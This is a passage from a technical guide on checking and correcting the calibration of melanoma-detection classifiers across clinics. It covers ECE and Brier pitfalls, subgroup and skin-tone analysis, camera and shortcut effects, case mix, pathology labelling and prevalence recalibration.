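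Models in other fields show both kinds of error. ADNEX estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. When Van Calster and colleagues examined its predictions for 894 women, the AUROC (0.91) and slope (0.93) were good, but the intercept was 0.81 and there were 23% more cancers than predicted. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use an Austrian test of a model for coronary artery disease as their case study. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predictions were both too high and too extreme. They also warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 don't guarantee a curve close to the diagonal. Errors in the middle of the range can offset each other.

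### The Brier score and ECE

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with y equal to 1 for melanoma and 0 for anything else:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. On average, the true probabilities get a better Brier score than any other set of scores, whereas other scores can match them on AUROC or ECE. The Brier score mixes ranking and calibration, so a hospital can't tell from a bad value which of the two went wrong. It also looks small when the disease is rare. If a fraction q of lesions are melanomas, giving every lesion the score q produces a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.0196 at a prevalence of 2%. (Van Calster and colleagues give 0.09 for a prevalence of 1%, but the formula gives 0.0099.) Dividing the Brier score by this baseline and subtracting the result from 1 gives the scaled Brier score, which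 is 0 for a classifier that always predicts the prevalence and 1 for a perfect one.

The expected calibration error averages the vertical distances between the points of the calibration plot and the diagonal:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |o_g − p_g|

n_g is the number of lesions in group g, o_g is the observed share of melanomas among them, and p_g is their average score. The measures respond differently to the four versions of the invented classifier in the table. The last two columns use the 5% threshold.

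| Scores | AUROC | Intercept | Slope | Brier score | ECE | Melanomas biopsied | Needless biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | 0.014 | 0 | 18 | 82 |
| Odds multiplied by 49 | 0.94 | −3.89 | 1 | 0.076 | 0.147 | 20 | 980 |
| Odds divided by 10 | 0.94 | 2.30 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% for every lesion | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier in the last row can't tell any lesion from any other, yet its ECE is a perfect zero.

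When melanoma is rare, scores that are too low can also raise ECE much less than scores that are too high. They can add at most the share of lesions that are melanomas, because scores cannot go below 0%. A classifier that scores every lesion 0% has an ECE of 0.02 at this clinic, even though it detects no melanomas. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* (Pınar, Yağın and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual ECE of published systems at 0.10 to 0.13, so a developer could present 0.02 as a marked improvement.

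Errors among the highest scores barely affect ECE for a similar reason. If the classifier scores ten of 1,000 lesions at 80% and only four of the ten are melanomas, the gap of 40 percentage points adds just 0.004 to ECE, because it applies to only 1% of the lesions. The error wouldn't change the biopsy decision at a 5% threshold, but it would matter to a patient who hears the number or to a clinic that uses it to decide who has surgery this week.

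### How grouping changes ECE

The ECE depends on how the clinic's lesions are grouped, even when the classifier and patients stay the same. With the correct scores, grouping lesions with the same score gives an ECE of 0. Ten groups of 100 lesions give 0.002, because the one melanoma among the 800 lowest-scoring lesions makes its group appear riskier than its score. Treating every lesion as its own group gives 0.028.

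Large groups can also hide errors, because overestimates and underestimates within a group can cancel. Suppose the 20 lesions scored 50% had included only two melanomas, and the 80 lesions scored 10% had included 16. The classifier would have put its two riskiest groups in the wrong order, and grouping by score would give an ECE of 0.016. If those 100 lesions were in one group, however, the average score would be 18% and the group would contain 18 melanomas, so it would contribute zero to ECE. Ten bins of equal width would keep the two groups separate and also give an ECE of 0.016. But the lowest bin, from 0% to 10%, holds most of the clinic's lesions and spans the 5% biopsy threshold, so errors above and below the threshold can cancel within it.

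*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this dependence on bins also makes ECE sensitive to small test sets. A hospital that reports ECE should therefore fix the number and type of bins in advance, state them, and show the plot.

### Confidence in the wrong diagnosis

In machine learning, expected calibration error (ECE) usually assesses a classifier's confidence in its top diagnosis. Roschewitz and colleagues, for example, define a classifier as well calibrated when that confidence matches how often the top diagnosis is correct. But a clinic deciding on biopsies needs the probability of melanoma, whether or not melanoma is the top diagnosis.

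Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 lesions an 80% probability of nevus, 19% of benign keratosis and 1% of melanoma, but 80 are actually nevi, ten are keratoses and ten are melanomas. The usual ECE is zero, because it checks only the top diagnosis, nevus, which has 80% confidence and is correct 80% of the time. The real risk of melanoma is ten times the score, and a clinic that removes lesions with a melanoma score of at least 5% would leave all ten melanomas in place.

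At a prevalence of 2%, nearly all top diagnoses are benign, so the usual ECE mostly measures whether the classifier is appropriately confident in benign diagnoses. If the classifier has only two categories, its confidence is 90% both for a lesion with a melanoma score of 90% and for one with a score of 10%, so the two fall into the same bin and their errors can cancel. When a product's documentation quotes an ECE, the hospital should first ask the manufacturer which probability it describes. The multi-category Brier score covers every diagnosis, but common benign diagnoses can dominate it too. For the biopsy decision, the hospital should calculate everything in this section from the melanoma score alone.

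### What a few melanomas can show

Checking the overall average requires the fewest cases. With 20 melanomas in 1,000 lesions, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1% for the underlying prevalence. If the scores add up to 20 expected melanomas, the ratio of observed to expected is 1, with an interval from about 0.65 to 1.5. A sample this size is enough to detect miscalibration in the classifier with balanced training, whose ratio was 0.12, but not in one that overstates risk by a quarter.

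A precise calibration curve needs far more data. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. Reaching that minimum at this clinic would again take about 10,000 lesions. According to the paper, reporting only the intercept and slope is acceptable for smaller samples.

Even the slope is uncertain in small samples. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a slope of 0.56 for a model tested on 160 women, of whom 23 had the disease. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 1.09, so the predictions could be anything from nearly useless to slightly too cautious. The paper also describes the intercept of −1.83 as underestimation, although a negative intercept normally means the opposite. The reported ECE of 0.341 shows that the model overestimated risk on average,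 which a plot would have made obvious. ECE can't exceed the average prediction plus the observed share of women with the disease, and that share was 14.7%, so the average prediction must have been at least 19%.

A hospital with few melanomas can still check whether the risk for each group of lesions is on the correct side of the biopsy threshold. At the invented clinic, the 800 lesions scored 0.125% included one melanoma, and the interval for their risk has an upper limit of 0.7%. The clinic can be confident that the risk for this group is below the 5% threshold if it has reliable diagnoses for these lesions. It can't be as confident about the 100 lesions scored 1%, because their interval extends to 5.4%.

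Significance tests are a poor substitute for these intervals. In a small sample, a test can miss serious miscalibration, and in a very large one it can reject a classifier whose errors are trivial. Van Calster and colleagues add that the p-value doesn't show the direction or size of the error. They also consider the common Hosmer–Lemeshow test outdated.

### Lesions without a biopsy

Verification bias can make the observed share of melanomas, shown on the plot's vertical axis, too high or too low. Suppose 100 lesions are scored 1% and one of them is a melanoma. If doctors biopsy only ten, including the melanoma because it looks suspicious, and the hospital plots only biopsied lesions, the observed share is 10% and the classifier seems to understate the risk tenfold. If doctors don't biopsy the melanoma and the hospital counts every lesion without a biopsy as benign, the observed share is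 0% and the classifier seems to overstate the risk. Adjusting the scores to match either plot would make them less accurate.

PROVE-AI included only biopsied lesions, and 95 of the 603 (16%) were melanomas. Its calibration results therefore apply to lesions that a dermatologist already wants to remove, which was the study's intended use. To check for selective recruitment, Marchetti and colleagues examined 408 other lesions that were biopsied in the same period but not enrolled. ADAE ranked these about as well as the enrolled lesions, with an AUROC of 0.862 against 0.857, and flagged similar shares of the lesions that were not melanoma (65% and 63%). But only 25 of the 408 (6%) were melanomas, and the odds of melanoma were almost three times as high among the enrolled lesions. Probabilities with the right average for the enrolled patients would probably have been much too high for the others,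 even though both groups came from the same dermatologists in the same months.

### Calibration by age, sex and skin type

A classifier's probabilities can be right on average but wrong for particular groups of patients. If it overstates the risk for young patients and understates it for old ones, the errors can cancel in the overall plot. The simplest check is a separate plot for each group, but a hospital has to choose the groups beforehand, and groups that combine several traits, such as older women with type III skin, soon become small.

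Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, in *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023), developed a test that searches for groups for which a classifier's scores are consistently wrong. It trains auxiliary models to predict, for each lesion, the gap between the classifier's score and the real risk. It then sorts other lesions by predicted gap and adds up the products of predicted and actual gaps. A large total indicates that such a group exists. To obtain a p-value, the test simulates diagnoses as if all the scores were correct and counts how often the total is at least as large. Shuffling one feature, such as age, and measuring how far the total falls shows how much that feature contributes.

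Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, applied this test to ADAE without retraining it. They used the 10,982 test images of the 2020 ISIC challenge, 261 of which show melanoma, and the 603 lesions from PROVE-AI. The auxiliary models received age, sex, the lesion's position on the body, the hospital, and ADAE's internal features. Only the PROVE-AI data include Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-step scale based on how skin reacts to sunlight, from I (always burns) to VI (deeply pigmented). Dominique and colleagues used skin type as a proxy for race, while acknowledging that the two are not equivalent.

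| Data | Group | Lesions | Melanomas | ADAE's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2020 | Under 50 | 5,306 | 67 | 0.942 |
| ISIC 2020 | 50 and over | 5,676 | 194 | 0.951 |
| ISIC 2020 | Women | 4,727 | 90 | 0.946 |
| ISIC 2020 | Men | 6,255 | 171 | 0.951 |
| PROVE-AI | Under 65 | 307 | 32 | 0.853 |
| PROVE-AI | 65 and over | 296 | 63 | 0.833 |
| PROVE-AI | Women | 324 | 32 | 0.804 |
| PROVE-AI | Men | 279 | 63 | 0.865 |
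| PROVE-AI | Skin type I | 46 | 16 | 0.856 |
| PROVE-AI | Skin type II | 333 | 57 | 0.831 |
| PROVE-AI | Skin type III | 202 | 19 | 0.871 |
| PROVE-AI | Skin type IV | 22 | 3 | 0.947 |

The test found miscalibration in both datasets and both directions, with every p-value reported as 0.0. On the ISIC images, the statistic was 127.33 for overestimated risk and 8.45 for underestimated risk. On PROVE-AI, the two statistics were nearly equal, at 9.26 and 9.51. Apart from the score itself, age contributed most to ADAE's miscalibration in all four tests. Sex contributed less, and skin type was not a notable contributor.

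The p-values are weaker evidence than they look, because Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero. Any departure from perfect calibration therefore counts, and no real classifier is perfectly calibrated. The statistics aren't in percentage points, and they partly reflect how many lesions entered each calculation, as Dominique and colleagues explain. ADAE's value of 127.33 still suggests that it overstates risk for many ISIC images. As support, they also cite ADAE's 3,157 false alarms at 95% sensitivity, compared with 2,469 and 2,294 for the second- and third-placed classifiers. That count depends only on how each classifier ranks the lesions, so it can't show that ADAE's scores are too high.

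The finding about age is plausible because melanomas made up 3.4% of the ISIC lesions in patients aged 50 and over but 1.3% in younger patients, and most of ADAE's networks take only the image as input. Dominique and colleagues also tested two of ADAE's networks separately. On the ISIC images, age was a leading factor in overestimation for the network without patient data but not for the one that receives it. But on PROVE-AI, age was the leading factor for both. The audit gives no intercept or plot for each age group, so a hospital can't tell from it which patients' risks ADAE overstates, or by how much. The hospital should make those plots itself, starting with age.

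### Darker skin

Dominique and colleagues write that ADAE was well calibrated by skin type on PROVE-AI, but the data can't support that for darker skin. Only 22 lesions, including three melanomas, were on type IV skin, and the dermatologists biopsied none on types V or VI. For type IV, the observed share of melanomas was 14%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 33%, so an average score anywhere in that range would fit. ADAE flagged all three melanomas, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 44%. Dominique and colleagues suggest that their statistical test may have missed an effect because so few patients had darker skin.

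Results for the lighter skin types are also uncertain. For the same 46 lesions on type I skin, the audit reports an AUROC of 0.856 for ADAE, whereas Marchetti and colleagues report 0.746. The two papers also divide the 603 lesions differently at age 65, which matters more because the audit's main finding is about age.

The large public collections are of limited use for checking calibration on darker skin. According to *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026), most HAM10000 cases are skin types I and II, which leaves little statistical power to assess darker skin. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) counts 1,407 images of types V and VI among 17,728 from ISIC, or 7.9%. That count is based on the colour of the skin in each photograph, not on an examination of the patient. It also covers all diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many of the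 images are of melanoma, which is the number that matters for checking calibration.

A hospital with few recorded melanomas on dark skin should publish the number of lesions and melanomas for each skin type and describe the classifier's probabilities for those patients as untested. Benign lesions can narrow the uncertainty a little. If a hospital follows up 50 low-scoring lesions on dark skin and finds no melanoma, the 95% interval for their melanoma risk still extends to 7%, above the 5% biopsy threshold. The hospital would need 73 such lesions to lower the upper limit to 5%, and it still wouldn't know what scores the classifier gives to melanomas on dark skin.

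## Finding out why accuracy and confidence change between sites

A hospital may find that a classifier misses more melanomas than its developers reported, or that its probabilities are far from the observed frequencies. The right response depends on the cause. For instance, rescaling the scores can correct for a difference in prevalence, but it won't enable the network to recognize a disease that was absent from its training images. The causes to distinguish are differences in prevalence, in cameras and image processing, in the mix and difficulty of cases, and in how pathologists label borderline lesions, as well as diseases absent from training. Two hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once, so a check for one cause has to hold the others as constant as possible.

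### Prevalence

By Bayes' rule, the odds of melanoma after seeing an image are the odds before seeing it multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

p / (1 − p) = L × q / (1 − q)

Here p is the probability that the lesion is a melanoma, q is the prevalence, and L is how many times more often such an image occurs among melanomas than among other lesions. Suppose melanomas look the same at both sites, and so do other lesions. L is then the same at both, and dividing one site's equation by the other's removes it:

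p_new / (1 − p_new) = p_old / (1 − p_old) × [q_new / (1 − q_new)] / [q_old / (1 − q_old)]

A lesion has a correct probability of 30% of being melanoma at a hospital where 16% of lesions are melanomas. Its odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429. The prevalence corresponds to odds of 0.190 at this hospital and 0.0204 at a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas. At the clinic, the lesion's odds are therefore 0.429 × 0.0204 / 0.190 = 0.046, or a probability of about 4.4%. The probability for the same photograph is far above a 5% biopsy threshold at the hospital but just below it at the clinic.

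If prevalence is the only difference, every lesion's odds of being melanoma are multiplied by 0.107. AUROC stays the same, as do sensitivity and specificity at an unchanged threshold. For a classifier that was well calibrated at the old site, the calibration slope stays at 1 and the intercept becomes log 0.107, or −2.23. The new site can calculate this intercept from the two prevalences and compare it with the one it observes. It should also compare the classifier's scores between the two sites, separately for melanomas and other lesions. In each group, the distribution of scores should be the same at both sites, apart from chance variation.

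Correcting a classifier's scores for a new site's prevalence often gives the wrong probabilities, because a change in prevalence often comes with a change in the mix of lesions. Suppose a referral hospital sees 1,000 suspicious lesions, including 160 melanomas, and its classifier correctly scores 100 of them at 30%. A second clinic sees the same kinds of suspicious lesions in the same numbers, but also photographs 7,000 obviously harmless moles, all of which score close to 0. Its prevalence is 160 in 8,000, or 2%. Correcting for this prevalence would lower the 30% scores to 4.4%, even though 30 of those 100 lesions are still melanomas. The clinic could detect the error from the calibration intercept, which would be near 0 instead of the −2.23 expected if the correction were right. Specificity would also be higher at the clinic. If the classifier cleared 588 of the hospital's 840 other lesions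 (70%), it would clear 7,588 of 7,840 at the clinic (97%).

In PROVE-AI, 16% of the enrolled lesions were melanomas, compared with 6% of the biopsied lesions outside the study, and ADAE performed about equally well on both groups. The formula therefore seems reasonable there, and it turns a correct 30% probability for an enrolled lesion into about 13% for one outside the study. In Barcelona, by contrast, DEXI cleared observed nevi much more often than removed ones, so the formula would give wrong probabilities when used between a clinic that photographs every mole and one that photographs only the moles it plans to remove.

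### Cameras and repeat photographs

Cameras differ in colour, sharpness, magnification and lighting. *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection* compares photographs of a colour chart with the chart's known values. Every device tested, including a widely used professional dermoscopy camera, deviated significantly from these values, and the LED lighting contributed substantially to the deviations. Software can change an image further by compressing, resizing or recolouring it. Chamarthi (2023), in *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, notes that a different imaging system alone can cause a distribution shift.

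Small changes to a photograph can alter a network's diagnosis. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, trained networks to tell melanomas from nevi and then rotated and mirrored the test photographs or changed their brightness and contrast. Depending on the image collection, these changes led to wrong diagnoses for 6.5% to 22% of lesions. In a set of 101 lesions that doctors had photographed for remote diagnosis, the network's score crossed the decision threshold in at least one version for 16. Real repeat photographs had a larger effect. Of 79 lesions with several photographs from the same visit, 24 (30%) received inconsistent diagnoses.

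The networks had been trained on rotated and brightened images, but some diagnoses still changed when images were altered. The median change in probability after an alteration was only 0.014, so many of the lesions whose diagnosis changed presumably had scores close to the threshold.

These networks are now old, but Hekler, Maron and colleagues (2023) found similar instability with a newer design in *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification*. They trained a network on the Vienna and Barcelona collections and tested it on 656 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. Dermatologists photographed each lesion six times, as in the ADAE study. Across three photographs of the same lesion, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.149 on average. This figure measures the change in score rather than how many diagnoses changed, so it can't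 be compared directly with the 30% from Young and colleagues.

Averaging the scores of six photographs raised the AUROC from 0.905 to 0.930 and lowered the ECE from 0.131 to 0.072. Averaging over altered copies of a single photograph gave almost the same AUROC, 0.929, but did not reduce how much scores varied between real photographs. ADAE's AUROC also rose when Heinlein and colleagues combined six photographs, but their study used the same hospitals and an overlapping period, so it probably includes many of the same lesions.

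A hospital can check for a camera effect without biopsies, because it only needs to compare the classifier's scores for the same lesion. It photographs a few dozen lesions twice with its own camera and twice with one of the kind that produced the training images. If the scores differ more between cameras than between two photographs from the same camera, the camera is a cause. A consistent shift in one direction matters most because it moves many lesions across the threshold. To test the software separately, the hospital can run the same original files through both sites' image processing. *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures* describes a similar way to take the photographs. One investigator used the same phone to photograph lesions through seven dermatoscopes, with and without polarisation, but human raters judged the images, not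 a classifier.

### Ink marks, rulers and image borders

A network can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training images for reasons unrelated to the disease. Doctors often draw around a suspicious lesion or lay a ruler beside it. If most training images with a ruler show melanoma, the network can reduce its cross-entropy by raising the melanoma score whenever a ruler appears. It will then overstate the risk at a hospital that puts a ruler in every photograph, and at a hospital that never uses one, it lacks a feature that helped it detect melanomas during training. Dark corners and the round edge of the dermatoscope's view can have a similar effect if they reveal which clinic took the picture.

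The best-known example is surgical ink. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a study in which a network rated several benign nevi as more suspicious when the skin next to them was marked, which significantly lowered its specificity. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, however, the 25 best entries recognised 71% of melanomas in images without pen marks but only 53% in images with them, according to the detailed results of Combalia and colleagues. The share of nevi that they called melanoma rose only from 7.6% to 9.8%. The marked lesions may have differed in other ways, but a hospital can't assume that ink always raises scores. The effect probably depends on which lesions the training clinics chose to mark.

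Developers often look for shortcuts using saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the score. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that for 52% of 3,000 skin images, more than 40% of this influence lay in the image border. Whether that is worrying depends on how wide the border is. A band one tenth of the image wide on each side would cover 36% of the picture, so even evenly spread influence would come close to the 40% threshold. The maps are also unstable. Adding faint random noise changed them markedly for a quarter of the images.

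A more direct test is to change the image and measure the score again. A hospital can photograph lesions before and after a doctor draws on the skin, or digitally cover the lesion and score only the rest of the image. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5 with the lesion covered, the network is using clues from outside it. Some of these clues may be legitimate, since sun-damaged skin around a lesion can indicate the patient's risk, but a ruler in the image is not a legitimate clue.

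Such tests need a control. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) reports how six classifiers trained on ISIC 2020 images responded to artificially altered images. Stronger pigmentation multiplied their predicted odds of melanoma by about 16 on average. Signs of regression, the pale or greyish areas where the immune system has destroyed part of a lesion, multiplied them by about 9. The experiment also included 18 control networks trained on shuffled diagnoses, which could not have learned anything about melanoma. Relative to the usual spread of each network's scores, the pigmentation effect averaged 1.01 in the real classifiers, but it was 0.88 or more in the strongest 5% of the controls. Darker pixels can evidently change a network's score even when it has learned nothing about melanoma. The result for regression was more convincing,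 with an average of 0.78 in the real classifiers and a cutoff of 0.43 for the strongest 5% of the controls.

### The mix and difficulty of cases

Two hospitals with the same cameras and prevalence can still see different kinds of lesions. The 25 best entries in the 2019 challenge recognised 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of unpigmented ones. They recognised 83% of pigmented nevi and 35% of unpigmented ones, and Combalia and colleagues found that the entries also recognised only 35% of nevi with a crust. An unchanged classifier will do worse at a clinic with many such lesions. Heinlein and colleagues suspected a cause of this kind for ADAE's many false alarms at hospital 3 in the German study.

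Some images are hard for both neural networks and dermatologists. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of network on the 2019 challenge images and looked for images that all of them misclassified. They found significantly more of these than would be expected by chance if every image were equally hard. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these difficult images and 80 easy ones that every network had classified correctly. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) between the dermatologists and the recorded diagnoses was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the difficult ones. The dermatologists also agreed less with each other on the difficult images. The differences would be smaller if the difficult images were compared with ordinary images instead of ones that every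 network had classified correctly. Poor photographs explain part of the difficulty, and some of the recorded diagnoses may be wrong.

In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a drop in accuracy comes from differences in the mix of diseases. The Google-funded study used ordinary photographs from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area and a network that ranks 419 skin conditions. The correct diagnosis was among the network's top three in 82.6% of test cases from its development data, but only 73.6% of new cases photographed by clinicians and 70.7% of those photographed by patients.

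Rikhye and colleagues then resampled the new cases so that disease categories appeared as often as in the development data. Accuracy rose to 83.6% and 79.1%. The clinics' dermatologists did about as well on the resampled cases as on the originals, which suggests that resampling had not just picked easier cases. Resampling the development cases to match the new clinics had a smaller effect. It lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 78.9%, which accounts for about four of the nine points lost on clinicians' photographs. The mix of diseases clearly mattered, but based on these two estimates, it could explain less than half of the loss or all of it.

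The network was also less accurate on harder cases. On clinicians' photographs, its top three diagnoses included the correct one in 82% of cases where three reviewing dermatologists agreed, and in 63% where they all disagreed. Age, sex and skin type were not associated with errors, but only 63 patients were recorded as having either of the two darkest skin types.

A melanoma clinic can make the same check by reweighting. It calculates specificity separately for each type of lesion at the old site, then averages the results using the new site's proportions. In Barcelona, DEXI's specificity was 76% for observed nevi and 47% for removed nevi, which combine to about 73% because 91% of the nevi were under observation. At a hospital where the two groups are equally common, DEXI should clear about 62% of nevi. If it does, the mix explains the whole difference, but if it clears only 50%, the hospital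 has to look for another cause. The clinic can reweight sensitivity in the same way, by the size or thickness of the melanomas, if both sites record them.

### Borderline lesions under the microscope

Some melanocytic lesions lie between nevus and melanoma even under the microscope, and two pathologists may label the same slide differently. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* includes a lesion whose label depended on one stain. The pathology report described an atypical growth of melanocytes with features of an unusual nevus, but the reviewers counted it as malignant because the stain showed widespread loss of p16, a protein that slows cell division. A hospital that doesn't order this stain, or gives it less weight, might have counted the lesion as benign.

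We can learn little about borderline lesions from published tests, because the 2019 ISIC challenge and HAM10000 left out unclear cases. A clinic has to count these lesions as either benign or melanoma, and its choice can change the results a great deal. Suppose two hospitals each examine 1,000 suspicious lesions, of which 140 are clearly melanomas and 40 are borderline. At each hospital, the classifier flags 133 of the clear melanomas and 20 of the borderline lesions. If the first hospital's laboratory calls every borderline lesion benign, sensitivity there is 133 out of 140, or 95%. If the second hospital's laboratory calls them all melanoma, sensitivity is 153 out of 180, or 85%. Calibration changes as well. If the classifier's scores add up to 160 expected melanomas at each hospital, that total is 14% too high at the first and 11% too low at the second.

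To check whether laboratories diagnose lesions differently, the hospitals can send a sample of slides, including all the borderline ones, to the same panel of pathologists, who should not see the original diagnosis or the classifier's score. If the difference in sensitivity disappears when it is recalculated with the panel's diagnoses, it came from differences between the laboratories. Where a panel is impractical, the hospital can calculate its results twice, counting borderline lesions first as benign and then as melanoma. If the difference between sites is larger than the difference between these two results, it needs another explanation.

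Diagnoses made by eye add errors. When three dermatologists judged the Stanford photographs in the *Disparities* study without the biopsy results, their majority opinion identified 71% of the malignant lesions overall, 72% on light skin and 59% on dark skin. A site that labels its unbiopsied lesions by expert opinion may therefore record some cancers as benign, more often in patients with dark skin. Datasets can also divide diagnoses into different categories. *BenchMD* (2023) merged the labels of the Barcelona, Vienna and Brazilian collections into five shared categories, but the labels within each category still varied in how specific they were.

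### Diseases absent from training

A conventional classifier has no output for "none of these". Its softmax divides 100% among the diagnoses on its list, using only the differences between the network's output numbers. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish melanoma, nevus and benign keratosis, and a clear melanoma produces the numbers 8, 6 and 5. Its melanoma score is 84%. A patch of eczema resembles none of the three and produces −4, −6 and −7. These numbers are all far lower, but the differences between them are the same, so the eczema also gets a melanoma score of 84%. A network with only the options "melanoma" and "other" has the same weakness, because it learned "other" from the lesions in its training images.

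The 2019 ISIC challenge tested this by including scars, inflammatory and infectious diseases, benign growths and normal skin variants that were missing from the training images. Teams could assign these to a ninth category. Combalia and colleagues found that the 25 best entries classified 47.1% of these images as malignant (32.4% as basal cell carcinoma, 7.8% as melanoma and 6.9% as squamous cell carcinoma). They assigned only 11% to the ninth category, the same as random guessing among nine options. The top algorithm correctly recognised 1.6%, compared with 26% for dermatologists.

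The entries confused conditions that look alike. Scars are often pink, as are many basal cell carcinomas, and the entries diagnosed 44% of scars as that cancer. They diagnosed melanoma in 31% of normal variants, a group that includes harmless dark patches. If a clinic had 100 images of conditions missing from the training data, in the challenge's proportions, about 47 would receive a malignant diagnosis, but only about eight would be called melanoma. A clinic that uses the classifier only to detect melanoma would therefore see far fewer false alarms than one that acts on every malignant diagnosis, unless it also flags lesions with low melanoma scores.

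High confidence doesn't show that a network was trained on the disease in an image. Young and colleagues tested a network trained only on melanomas and nevi on images of 132 actinic keratoses (rough, sun-damaged patches that can become cancerous) and 1,518 seborrhoeic keratoses, which are benign. Its confidence on these images was similar to its confidence on melanomas.

Adding the missing diagnoses to a network's list of answers may not be enough, because its internal features may not distinguish them. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, froze a network trained on HAM10000 and the 2019 challenge images and fitted a simple new output layer to its internal features. Balanced accuracy was 0.62 on the familiar tumours. On photographs of mostly non-cancerous conditions, such as rashes and infections, it was 0.21 for seven broad categories, where guessing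 would give 0.14. DermLIP, a network trained on a much wider range of skin diseases, reached 0.36. The cancer network's features apparently lacked much of the information needed to tell one rash from another. But the new images were also ordinary photographs instead of dermoscopic ones, so unfamiliar diseases can't explain the whole drop.

To check for this cause, a hospital compares the diagnoses it sees with the developer's training list and runs the classifier on local images of every condition missing from that list. It counts how many of these images the classifier flags, then repeats the main test without them to see how far performance recovers. Rare cancers deserve particular attention because the challenge's images of conditions missing from the training data were mostly benign, so they can't be used to estimate how often a classifier would miss an unfamiliar malignant tumour.

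### Skin tone and rare disease

Diverse Dermatology Images brings several of these causes together. The collection has 208 photographs of light skin (types I and II), 241 of types III and IV, and 207 of dark skin (types V and VI), with between 48 and 74 malignant lesions in each group. Its creators matched the light-skin group to the dark-skin group by diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* reports these AUROCs for separating malignant from benign lesions:

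| Classifier | Original test | All 656 images | Common diseases only | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Leaving out uncommon diseases recovered only about a third of the loss for ModelDerm and a sixth for the HAM10000 network. The collection consists of clinical photographs, so these figures can't be used to predict the loss for a dermoscopic classifier at another dermoscopy clinic.

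All three classifiers did worse on dark skin. With about 48 cancers in each group, the margin of error for a difference between two AUROCs is roughly ±0.13. The HAM10000 network's gap of 0.15 is therefore fairly convincing, but ModelDerm's gap of 0.09 is not, and it disappeared among common diseases. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, whereas the other two networks were trained mainly on images of white patients.

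Further training on the collection closed the gap. DeepDerm reached an AUROC of 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network reached 0.74 and 0.77. This suggests that missing training data was one cause of the gap, but the extra images also gave the networks examples of Stanford's smartphone photographs and rarer diseases, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of skin tone.

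Tests of later models have not settled the matter. Kunwor and colleagues tested four networks on the collection, including DermLIP and two other recent models, and found gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The worst group was the lightest for the cancer-trained network and the darkest for DINOv3, a general-purpose image model. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so noise alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of the three. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis, found that AUROC averaged 0.07 lower on darker skin.

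Reports of better overall performance are hard to interpret for the Diverse Dermatology Images collection. The model in *DermINO* (2025) had an average AUROC 0.53 percentage points higher than its closest competitor's, but the average covers this collection and others, so a model could raise it without doing any better on dark skin. Separate results for dark skin would still be imprecise. In *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026), each test split has 41 images of dark skin, and only about ten of them would be malignant if the split matched the collection's usual proportion. One more missed cancer would then lower the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points.

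## Correcting the probabilities for a new site

Recalibration adjusts a trained classifier's probabilities by passing each score through a formula, without retraining the network. The simplest formula requires no diagnosed local lesions, while the most flexible requires several hundred melanomas.

Most of the formulas work on the log-odds of the melanoma score p:

z = log(p / (1 − p))

A raw log-odds score of 2 means a probability of 88%. A score of 0 means 50%, and negative scores mean less than 50%.

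### Prevalence correction

If two sites differ only in prevalence, Bayes' rule multiplies every lesion's odds by the same factor, as the previous section showed. On the log-odds scale, this becomes an addition:

z_new = z + log(q_new / (1 − q_new)) − log(q_old / (1 − q_old))

For a classifier trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, the term added to the raw score at a clinic with 2% prevalence is −3.89. A raw score of 2 becomes −1.89, which corresponds to a 13% probability of melanoma.

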